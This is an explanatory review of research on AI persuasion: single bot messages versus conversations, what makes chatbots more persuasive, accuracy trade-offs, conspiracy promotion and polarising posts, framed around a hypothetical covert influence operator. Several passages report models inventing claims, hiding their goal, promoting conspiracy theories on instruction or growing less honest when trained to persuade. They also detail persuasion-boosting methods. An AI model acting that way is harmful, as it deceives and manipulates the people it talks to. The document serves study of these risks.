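That 82 per cent figure is not very reliable, because the calculation fitted five coefficients and a baseline to only 12 results. Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting, which means mistaking chance variation in the data for a pattern. One of the coefficients implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The analysis also left out an obvious possible explanation, the skill of the human persuaders, even though a model has to be more persuasive to match a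 professional than to match a bored volunteer.

Seven of the 12 results came from one-way messages, and none of those involved a model newer than GPT-4.

### Tests from 2026

Few studies have tested single messages written by newer models, because researchers now mostly study conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included models as recent as GPT-5.4, and Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign videos. Two studies from 2026 did test single messages, but both used models that were available by mid-2025.

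In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults to write paragraphs giving their political opinions. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version for each person from a rating, some notes or the person's own draft. In June 2026 the team showed a selection of both to 7,996 new readers. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further than the human ones.

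The advantage depended on how much the AI had changed the impression that the writer made. AI-assisted text was 2.9 points more persuasive when that impression had changed a lot, but there was no significant difference when it had changed little. In the main study, which used a separate group of readers, writers with AI help seemed better informed, more confident and more extreme in their opinions, yet also friendlier and less angry. The changes were largest for the weakest writers. Those who seemed unconfident in their own paragraphs gained 18 points in perceived confidence on a 100-point scale, compared with under 3 for those who already seemed confident.

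Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested messages closer in length to a bot's post. Participants saw six appeals for cancer charities, each at most 280 characters long and laid out like a post on X, and divided a bonus of ten cents between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, with 658 people, an appeal by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 received 14.2 per cent of the bonus on average and one by a student trained in behavioural science received 12.7 per cent. In the second, with 642 people, the figures were 13.3 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 10.5 per cent for lay writers competing for a cash prize. Tailoring the appeal to the reader increased donations in the second experiment but not in the first.

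Giving a few cents to fight cancer is very different from changing sides in a political argument. Still, the model's lead was larger over the lay writers than over the trained ones, as we would expect if much of that lead comes from weak human writing. Caffier and colleagues offer the same explanation, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

### The missing comparison with spam

None of the experiments above directly tested whether that pattern extends to spam, though it might, since spam is weaker than anything a paid volunteer would write. Their human texts were propaganda articles, essays and appeals by people with money at stake, and messages that had already worked once. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a state-backed website, compared articles from before and after the site adopted AI tools, but those were also full news articles rather than spam.

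The closest thing to a comparison with spam is an unintended one in a 2024 preprint on model size, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. It describes the output of its smallest models as off-topic and incoherent. The team estimated that models that met, on average, no more than two of the three basic requirements were entirely unpersuasive. So a competent model should easily beat spam that readers cannot understand or that has nothing to do with the subject.

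Much political spam is legible, stays on topic and takes the intended side. For example, "SAY NO to the lead rule!!! Save Miller Park!!!" would probably get full marks, although, unlike a good message, it gives no reasons. The study did not test slogans.

Even without such a test, the existing results suggest a limit on how large the advantage could be. If a spam post has no effect on its reader, the advantage of a model's message is its whole effect compared with reading nothing relevant, which was about 2 to 4 points in the experiments by Bai and Argyle and about 6 for the average model in the size study. The advantage would be smaller if the spam persuades anyone, and larger only if it annoys people so much that they turn against the cause.

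This limit applies to one reading of one message on a familiar policy, by someone paid to read it. Outside a survey, most people never see the spam or scroll straight past it, so a message that holds their attention would have a larger advantage. But showing each participant a single post removes spam's one advantage, repetition. A fair test would put forty copies of the slogan in one group's comment thread and a single well-written comment in another's, and let both groups scroll freely.

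## Does a bot that argues back persuade more than a single message?

Usually it does. In the largest set of experiments so far, a conversation with a language model changed people's opinions about 50% more than a single message from the same model. But much of that advantage seems to come from conversations holding more information. When researchers made a model reply as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than well-coached human debaters.

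### Arguing back or just saying more?

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two formats in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, which covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In the conversations, participants had between two and ten exchanges with a model. They could leave after two without losing any pay, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. Other participants read one message of about 200 words. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. (The paper gives the first gain as 41 per cent, but 2.9 is 48 per cent of 6.1.)

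Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from conversation, perhaps because their conversations were so short. Neither design separates arguing back from simply saying more, because a seven-turn conversation contains far more text than a 200-word message. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a comparison that helps a little. The team recruited 903 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to explain why. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-5.2, while others received a single message in which the model answered their reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points on a 0–100 scale after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in a control group that chatted about something else. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the team estimated that the single message had 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 58 to 101 per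 cent.

In Hackenburg's study, a single message was about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation, so most of the effect does not seem to require back-and-forth. Costello's messages may have come closer to matching a conversation because they responded to what the person had just written. A bot can also do this if it replies to someone's comment, but not if it posts to nobody in particular.

### Training, instructions and personal details

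*The Levers of Political Persuasion* also tested what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model went with a gain of only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the team believed to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. This difference presumably came from changes OpenAI made in later training.

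The team also trained models specifically to persuade. The method that worked used a reward model, a second model trained on earlier conversations to predict which reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of two openly available models by 2.3 points, from 7.3, but that of leading commercial models by only about 0.6 points, from 9.8. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

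With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But building the reward model took more than 56,000 conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured, which a covert operation would struggle to collect.

The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6, the best result of the eight strategies tested. Two methods that psychologists have recommended did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive: moral reframing, which means arguing from values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening without judgement and sharing personal experience.

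Personal details added very little to the persuasive effect. The team gave models the participants' starting opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. On average this raised the effect by 0.43 points, from a base of 8.5, and no version gained more than 1 point. The study was large enough to show that the gain is real, but the gain is about a fifth of that from telling the model to use facts.

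Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal details would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed.

### Elections and advertisements

Preferences between well-known candidates are harder to move. *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) tested whether chatbots could move them two months before the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026).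 The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. By 2024 most Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, while few had probably thought much about psychedelics, so the chatbots may have had more to tell people about the ballot measure than about Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that discussing a candidate's policies worked better than discussing personality, and that roughly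 a third of the effect remained a month later.

Lin's comparison with advertisements relied on other people's experiments. The 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, with seven models and 19,145 participants, compared chatbots and a human advocate directly, but only on college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The team had planned a second comparison on the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. The team instead used a result from its own earlier study, in which the advertisement had moved 9.7 per cent of people. After adjusting for differences between the two samples, the team estimated its effect at 5.9 percentage points, against 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots were more persuasive with or without the adjustment, but the size of their lead depends heavily on it.

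In the benchmark's second experiment, which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error are wide, but Claude also ranked first and Grok last on average when the team analysed each issue separately.

### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

An advertisement is a low benchmark for a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Hackenburg and another team first released in June 2026, compared models with skilled persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human or AI.

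The weakest human group was ordinary survey workers. The second group had got through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The third was debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues themselves, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The fourth group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each group except the survey workers won £1,000.

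| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The team found nobody among the 275 survey workers, tournament winners and debaters who reliably beat the AI, so low averages caused by weak human performers can't alone explain its lead. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

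The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

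The effects had faded a great deal when the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The share that lasts, in the formula for lasting influence, may therefore be around 40 per cent at one month but only about 14 per cent at ten.

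A covert bot does have one advantage over a declared campaign, which is that it can hide its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot running on GPT-5.6, on issues where earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. Opinion moved by 12.6 points when the chatbot carried no label and by 13.1 when a label identified it as AI, so the label did not weaken the effect. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, the shift fell by about half, to 6.3 points.

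### How many claims can a bot make?

The leading explanation for these results is that chatbots persuade people by giving them many relevant factual claims. Researchers call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. For example, "Dogs bit eleven people in Miller Park last year" would count as one claim, whether or not it is true, but "Funny who the council listens to" would not count.

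Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and for 75 per cent among commercial models. In the comparison with experts, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion among the human and AI groups. When the team adjusted for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a significant advantage over people.

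These are mostly correlations, and a chatbot that makes more claims may differ in other ways. Removing the facts is a more direct test. In the other experiment in *Just the Facts*, with 1,290 people, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 to argue against conspiracy theories without using evidence or reasoning. Belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the normal version. Lin's chatbots also became much less persuasive without facts. Chen and colleagues object that banning facts might make a model worse at arguing in general, so the missing facts might not explain the whole loss.

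Their own results are the main evidence against the theory. They tested the instruction that had worked best in Hackenburg's study, which was to concentrate on facts, and found no overall benefit. It added about 3 percentage points to the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and of Grok 4, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0. When another model rated the conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers had no association with opinion change. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest association. The causation may be reversed, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone it is already persuading. The ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made, so the two sets of findings contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

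The number of claims is still the best-supported explanation for most of the AI's advantage. But GPT-5's result shows that telling a bot to cite more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

### Fifty-one words and ninety-two seconds

If the AI wins by producing more information, making it write less and more slowly should help its opponents. In the first experiment with experts, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore gave some of the AIs a target of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply.

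Forty-three of the human debaters returned for about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had changed minds, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. The coaching raised their persuasive effect by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant, and the unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 points and a 95 per cent interval of about 1.7 points either way. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice the fall in their ratings of how well it understood them.

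The result fits the information theory, except that the coached debaters matched an AI that made far more claims. Coaching led them to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies that they ended up making fewer than five, while the AI made 12. People may get more out of each claim, or the benefit of extra claims may shrink as the number rises. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so we cannot tell which of the two mattered.

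*Just the Facts* found that halving the length of the conversations did not make them measurably less persuasive. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the shortened replies still averaged about 200 words, nearly four times the length of the restricted AI's, and the comparison could reliably detect only a loss of at least 6 or 7 points.

The restricted AI is the most relevant case for social media. A 280-character post holds roughly 50 words, so a bot writing posts of that length cannot make 37 claims in a few replies. The leads over human experts in the table above therefore probably do not apply to it. It might still be as persuasive as a very well-prepared person, and it would cost much less because a model can hold thousands of slow conversations at once, while a debater can argue with only one stranger at a time.

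However, the restricted AI needed a conversation of about six replies, with around two claims in each, to move people by nearly 10 points, and the people it talked to were paid to take part. None of these experiments tested a single 50-word reply in the middle of an argument, which is what a bot in a comment thread would usually get to write. They also didn't measure the effect on people who read an exchange without joining in, and these readers may far outnumber the participants in a public thread.

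The operator also faces a trade-off between being persuasive and seeming human. Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one. A 300-word reply that arrives within a second is more persuasive, but under a newspaper story it would look nothing like an ordinary reader's comment.

### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across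 the study. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and Lin's, told Scientific American that a chatbot eventually runs out of accurate evidence and starts making things up.

The false claims look more like a by-product than a reason the bots persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. But falsehoods did not reduce persuasion much either, since people rarely noticed them. In the comparison with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

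Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the truth has an advantage. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version changed belief about as much, raising it by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Very large changes were more common towards the truth, though. When the version without safeguards argued against the theory, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour.

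Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect when promoting conspiracy theories to 4.6 points and barely changed its effect when debunking them. Part of the drop came from the about 15 per cent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. In the others, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, and a fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would find little to correct.

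An operator has no reason to give a bot that instruction, so the protection has to come from the model's developer. In the team's last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed instructions to promote the theory and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when given those instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

The researchers were able to reverse the damage. After the unrestricted GPT-4o had promoted a theory, they told participants that the AI had misled them and had a second chatbot correct its false claims. Belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. People who meet a covert bot don't get such an explanation from its operator.

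Truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to share. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to publish it. After a debunking conversation, the share willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22. After conversations promoting the theory, the share willing to publish a supportive post rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and no increase was statistically significant. Nobody published anything, and people may be less careful in real life. But if the pattern holds, an operation that relies on real users to spread false claims would gain less from convincing them than the changes in belief suggest.

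## Does polarising framing change minds, or mainly attract attention and harden camps?

Posts that attack the other side often spread further than other posts. In a field experiment, seeing more of them for a week made Americans feel slightly colder towards the opposing party. There is much less evidence that hostility changes people's positions on policy. When researchers had a language model argue in the voice of a political party, its messages were no more persuasive overall than its ordinary ones.

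### Converting, strengthening and dividing

An operator may use divisive content to convert opponents, strengthen supporters or make two groups dislike each other. Success at one aim can mean failure at another. Suppose old residents of Miller Park give the lead rule an average of 30 points out of 100, newcomers give it 70, and each group rates its warmth towards the other at 50. An operator who opposes the rule and talks some newcomers out of it might lower their average to 65, which would narrow the gap between the groups from 40 points to 35. If the operator instead hardened the old residents' opposition and their average fell to 25, the gap would widen to 45. If the groups' warmth towards each other fell to 40 but their views on the rule stayed the same, the gap in support for the rule would still be 40 points.

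The gap in support for the rule measures issue polarisation, and the warmth ratings measure affective polarisation. Converting opponents reduces issue polarisation in this example, so an operator whose real goal is division would not want to convert them.

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) explain in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that affective polarisation in the United States grew steeply between 2016 and 2020 and reached its highest level in 40 years, while researchers still disagree about whether policy views have moved apart. Most of the growth came from colder feelings towards the other party rather than warmer feelings towards people's own.

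### How far do hostile posts spread?

Rathje and his co-authors collected 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from the years before the 2020 election. They counted the words in each post that referred to either political side, such as politicians' names or "leftist". Each extra word about the opposing side (the "out-group") was associated with about 67 per cent more shares, while each negative emotional word was associated with only 14 per cent more. Words about the author's own side had no significant association with shares. Posts about the out-group also drew many more "angry" and "haha" reactions.

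The method counts mentions of opponents, which are not always hostile. One of the most shared posts from liberal media only announced that President Trump had been impeached. The posts also came from famous accounts with large partisan followings. The increase per word was 99 per cent for members of Congress but 41 per cent for news outlets, so the effect seems to depend on who is posting, and a new bot account has no followers.

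In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate", in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each such word was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. But positive language did better than negative language on same-sex marriage, where most tweets in the sample were supportive. Positive moral-emotional words were associated with 92 per cent more retweets on that topic, and negative ones with 13 per cent fewer.

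Burton, Cruz and Hahn, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, objected that the usual significance tests and correlations are poorly suited to such noisy data. The finding has since held up in other datasets, although the estimate has shrunk. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that each moral-emotional word was associated with a 15 per cent increase in sharing in 849,266 new observations, and 12 per cent when they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories. More data cannot show whether the words cause the increase, because people who write angrily may also choose more newsworthy subjects.

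Hostility does not always attract the most engagement, either. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan accounts around two events in July 2024, Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race and the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Hostility towards the other side was usually the strongest predictor of engagement for both parties, but immediately after these events solidarity with one's own side became more important.

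### Does a post that spreads also persuade?

Neither Rathje's study nor Brady's measured opinions, so persuasion has to be inferred from sharing. One of several reasons to doubt that inference is that the extra readers may already agree. On gun control and climate change, Brady's team found that moral-emotional words increased retweets more on the author's own side than on the other. Such sharing may help an operator strengthen existing support, but it does little to win converts.

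Hostile wording may also put opponents off. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) ran five experiments with 2,498 people and found that adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more willing to share them. This is better evidence of cause than the Twitter data, although it measures willingness to share rather than actual sharing. People who shared such messages looked more loyal to their own side, but also less open-minded and, to people on the other side, less worth talking to.

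*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 participants, found that language models were less persuasive when people thought the models were politically biased. The experiment concerned chatbots and popular misconceptions, so it is only indirect evidence about bots that pose as ordinary people with a grievance.

A polarising post can attract more readers without persuading more people. Suppose one more attack on the other side brings a post 67 per cent more readers, which is a generous assumption because Rathje measured shares, not readers. If the attack also makes the post 40 per cent less persuasive to each reader, total persuasion stays about the same (1.67 × 0.6 ≈ 1). If persuasiveness falls further, the operator gets more readers but fewer converts. If all the extra readers already agreed, they would add no converts even if the post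 stayed just as persuasive. Nobody has measured both effects for the same set of posts, so we do not know whether the extra readers make up for any lost persuasiveness in practice.

### What a week of hostile posts does

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested how hostile posts affect readers by changing how many of them people saw on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, in 2025. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model scored every political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The team classed a post as hostile if it had at least four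 of these features. About a tenth of the posts that participants normally saw met this standard.

The team ran two experiments in parallel, each with a control group whose feeds were left unchanged. After three days of normal feeds, for a week the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in the other. It added an average of about 11 posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds and chosen to match the reader's politics.

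Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 4.1), while those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Extra hostile posts also raised anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 in surveys inside the feed, but neither intervention had a detectable effect on emotions by the final survey.

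Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of growth in American affective polarisation. The comparison makes the changes sound larger than they are, because the intervals reach almost to zero and the last measurement came the day after the experiment ended. Three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience on X, though, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

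This is the best evidence that divisive posts can make people dislike each other. It also makes the earlier null results on Russian trolls easier to interpret, because Bail and colleagues' main comparison was too small to reliably detect a change of 2.5 points. But the experiment does not show that a bot could produce the same effect. People had apparently written most of the posts, X's algorithm had already selected them for somebody's feed, and the extension then showed them to readers. A bot operator would have to get posts in front of readers without their cooperation.

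The experiment also complicates the claim that hostility attracts attention. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Rathje's out-group words may have partly identified posts about politics in general, but this can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because words about the author's own side also mark a post as political and had no such effect. Sharing was also rare in Piccardi's experiment, which makes differences hard to detect. People who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 per cent in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

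### Models that write in partisan voices

A language-model bot could attack the other party or sound like a member of the reader's own. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the second approach in late 2023. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 187 words for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that American elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. It wrote some without a role and others using the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican. Eight professional political consultants wrote a further set. The 4,955 participants, about half from each party, read one message on each subject or, in the control group, none.

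The partisan voice made little difference overall. GPT-4's messages in the voice of the reader's own party were 1.2 points more persuasive than its ordinary messages when they argued for a statement and 1.3 points less persuasive when they argued against it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Matching the voice to the reader's party made little difference on average. The two exceptions were both positions more common on the American right. A matching voice made messages claiming that elections are rigged 4.3 points more persuasive, and messages against vaccine mandates 3.7 points more persuasive. It made no significant difference in the other four cases.

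Writing in the voice of the reader's party, GPT-4 beat the consultants by 6.7 points when claiming that elections are rigged, by 5.9 when opposing vaccine mandates and by 4.9 when supporting deportation. On the three opposite positions, neither was significantly more persuasive. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at arguing for positions they rejected, although their right-leaning messages were no shorter than their left-leaning ones. Republican consultants might well have closed the gap. GPT-4 was also more persuasive than the consultants overall without playing a role, which suggests that its lead did not come from the partisan voice.

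GPT-4's role-play was fairly weak. Readers identified the party it was imitating only 46 per cent of the time, perhaps because the team had told it not to name a party or mention "liberals" or "conservatives". Earlier research had found such cues persuasive, and a real operation would have no reason to avoid them. The team also asked for arguments that a partisan would find convincing, not for attacks on opponents. The experiment is therefore a good test of the effect of sounding like the reader's own side, but a poor test of the effect of showing contempt for the other side.

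Contempt and argument may have different effects. Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by making many factual claims, whereas "Funny who the council listens to" might turn a reader against newcomers without making any. But facts can be hostile too. A bot that listed every dog bite involving a newcomer's pet, perhaps accurately, might both raise support for the rule and make newcomers less welcome. To separate the effect of hostility from that of the facts, researchers would need to keep the facts the same, vary the hostility, and measure both policy views and warmth towards the other group, which none of these studies did.

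### Can AI make supporters more certain?

In the main test so far, GPT-4 made people less confident in their political beliefs, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found no evidence that GPT-4 could make people more confident. In the experiment, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4 about subjects such as housing, immigration and economic policy. The researchers told GPT-4 to either strengthen or weaken each person's stated view, and a control group had a conversation about something other than politics. The result is unexpected because strengthening supporters looks like the easiest job for a bot, which only has to tell them what they want to hear.

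This may be partly because people with strong opinions have little room to become more certain. They have also heard most of the arguments for their own side, but good arguments from the other side may be new to them. Lin's election chatbots fit this pattern, as they were particularly effective with opposition voters. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* notes that even people with strong partisan identities shifted.

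Some evidence points in the other direction. Robb Willer, who worked on the experiments with Bai and colleagues, told Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, that the model's messages most affected people who already supported the policy. If support rises by 4 points among supporters and 2 among opponents, both groups have moved towards the policy but are 2 points further apart. A persuasive message can therefore increase issue polarisation without turning anyone against the policy.

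The two findings do not necessarily conflict. Willer's team measured how much people supported a policy after reading one message, while the GPT-4 experiment measured how confident people were after a conversation. Someone could rate their support for a smoking ban at 85 instead of 80 without feeling surer about it. For an operator, it matters more that both teams used old models. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and a newer model might be better at using flattery to make people more certain.

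*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) suggests another way camps might harden. It looked at ordinary users' political discussion on social media after the release of ChatGPT. Discussion became more ideologically polarised, mainly because of how AI-assisted comments responded to posts from the same side. Replies to the other side became slightly more moderate, but not enough to offset this. Affective polarisation did not increase, possibly because ChatGPT's default style is measured and polite, though a malicious operator could tell a model to be rude. The study compares what people wrote rather than what readers came to believe, and other things that changed after ChatGPT's release may have affected the results.

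### Experiments on dislike between parties

Most recent experiments on AI and affective polarisation have tried to reduce it. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, found that people felt less hostile towards the other party after contact with an AI that stood in for one of its supporters. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), polarisation fell after Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that defied their expectations of a party, with a voice from their own side disagreeing with them or one from the other side agreeing. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, found, though, that the benefits of arguing about politics with AI help depended on how the dialogue was designed.

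These results suggest that conversations with a model can change how groups feel about each other, but they don't show that a model could increase hostility as easily as it reduces it. People often have an exaggerated picture of their opponents, so meeting a reasonable opponent may correct that picture, while meeting an unpleasant one only confirms it. However, Piccardi's two experiments produced changes of about the same size in both directions. Few experiments have tried to increase hostility between participants, perhaps because it is hard to get ethics approval for them.

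Knowing that they are talking to a machine may itself calm people down. Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and a colleague gave people identical messages arguing against their views and told some of them that an AI had written the text. Walsh reports that these people were more open to the argument and, in one experiment, felt less animosity towards the opposing side. They thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on winning than a person. A covert bot loses this advantage by pretending to be human, but that doesn't matter to an operator who wants people to resent each other.

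### Scissor statements

In Scott Alexander's 2018 short story ["Sort by Controversial"], employees of a technology company train a network to predict controversy and try it on an archive of 1.7 billion online comments. It learns to write "scissor statements", which LessWrong's *Scissors statements* defines as sentences chosen to cause incendiary disagreement because many people disagree sharply about them and care a lot. In an extract on Boing Boing, a statement about the design of the company's own software splits four colleagues two against two. The narrator is sure that the other two have misunderstood the question, but one of them insists that he understands it and that his opponents are just bad programmers.

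Language models could already write text that seemed divisive in 2022. For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), people rated messages that models had written to split a group, a tactic called "wedging". They found the messages from a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model significantly more divisive than those from three competing models, but nobody tested whether the messages actually divided readers.

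*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) trained models for the opposite task, writing statements that people with different opinions could accept. Its results give some idea of how well a model can learn what people will agree on. On questions where a group was split, about 66 per cent of the best model's statements were less divisive than the group's starting positions, compared with 55 per cent for a model that had only received instructions. The training helped, but not dramatically. A scissor statement also has to make people think worse of each other, which disagreement alone may not do. Residents might split evenly over whether the benches in Miller Park should be green or brown without any ill will.

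El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to the story's training method by rewarding models for winning over simulated audiences. The models also became less honest as a side effect. In sales pitches, one model's rate of misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent when the simulated buyers had detailed biographies, but by only 8.5 per cent when they had simple demographic profiles. Because the results depend so much on how the simulated audience is described, they may not carry over to a real one.

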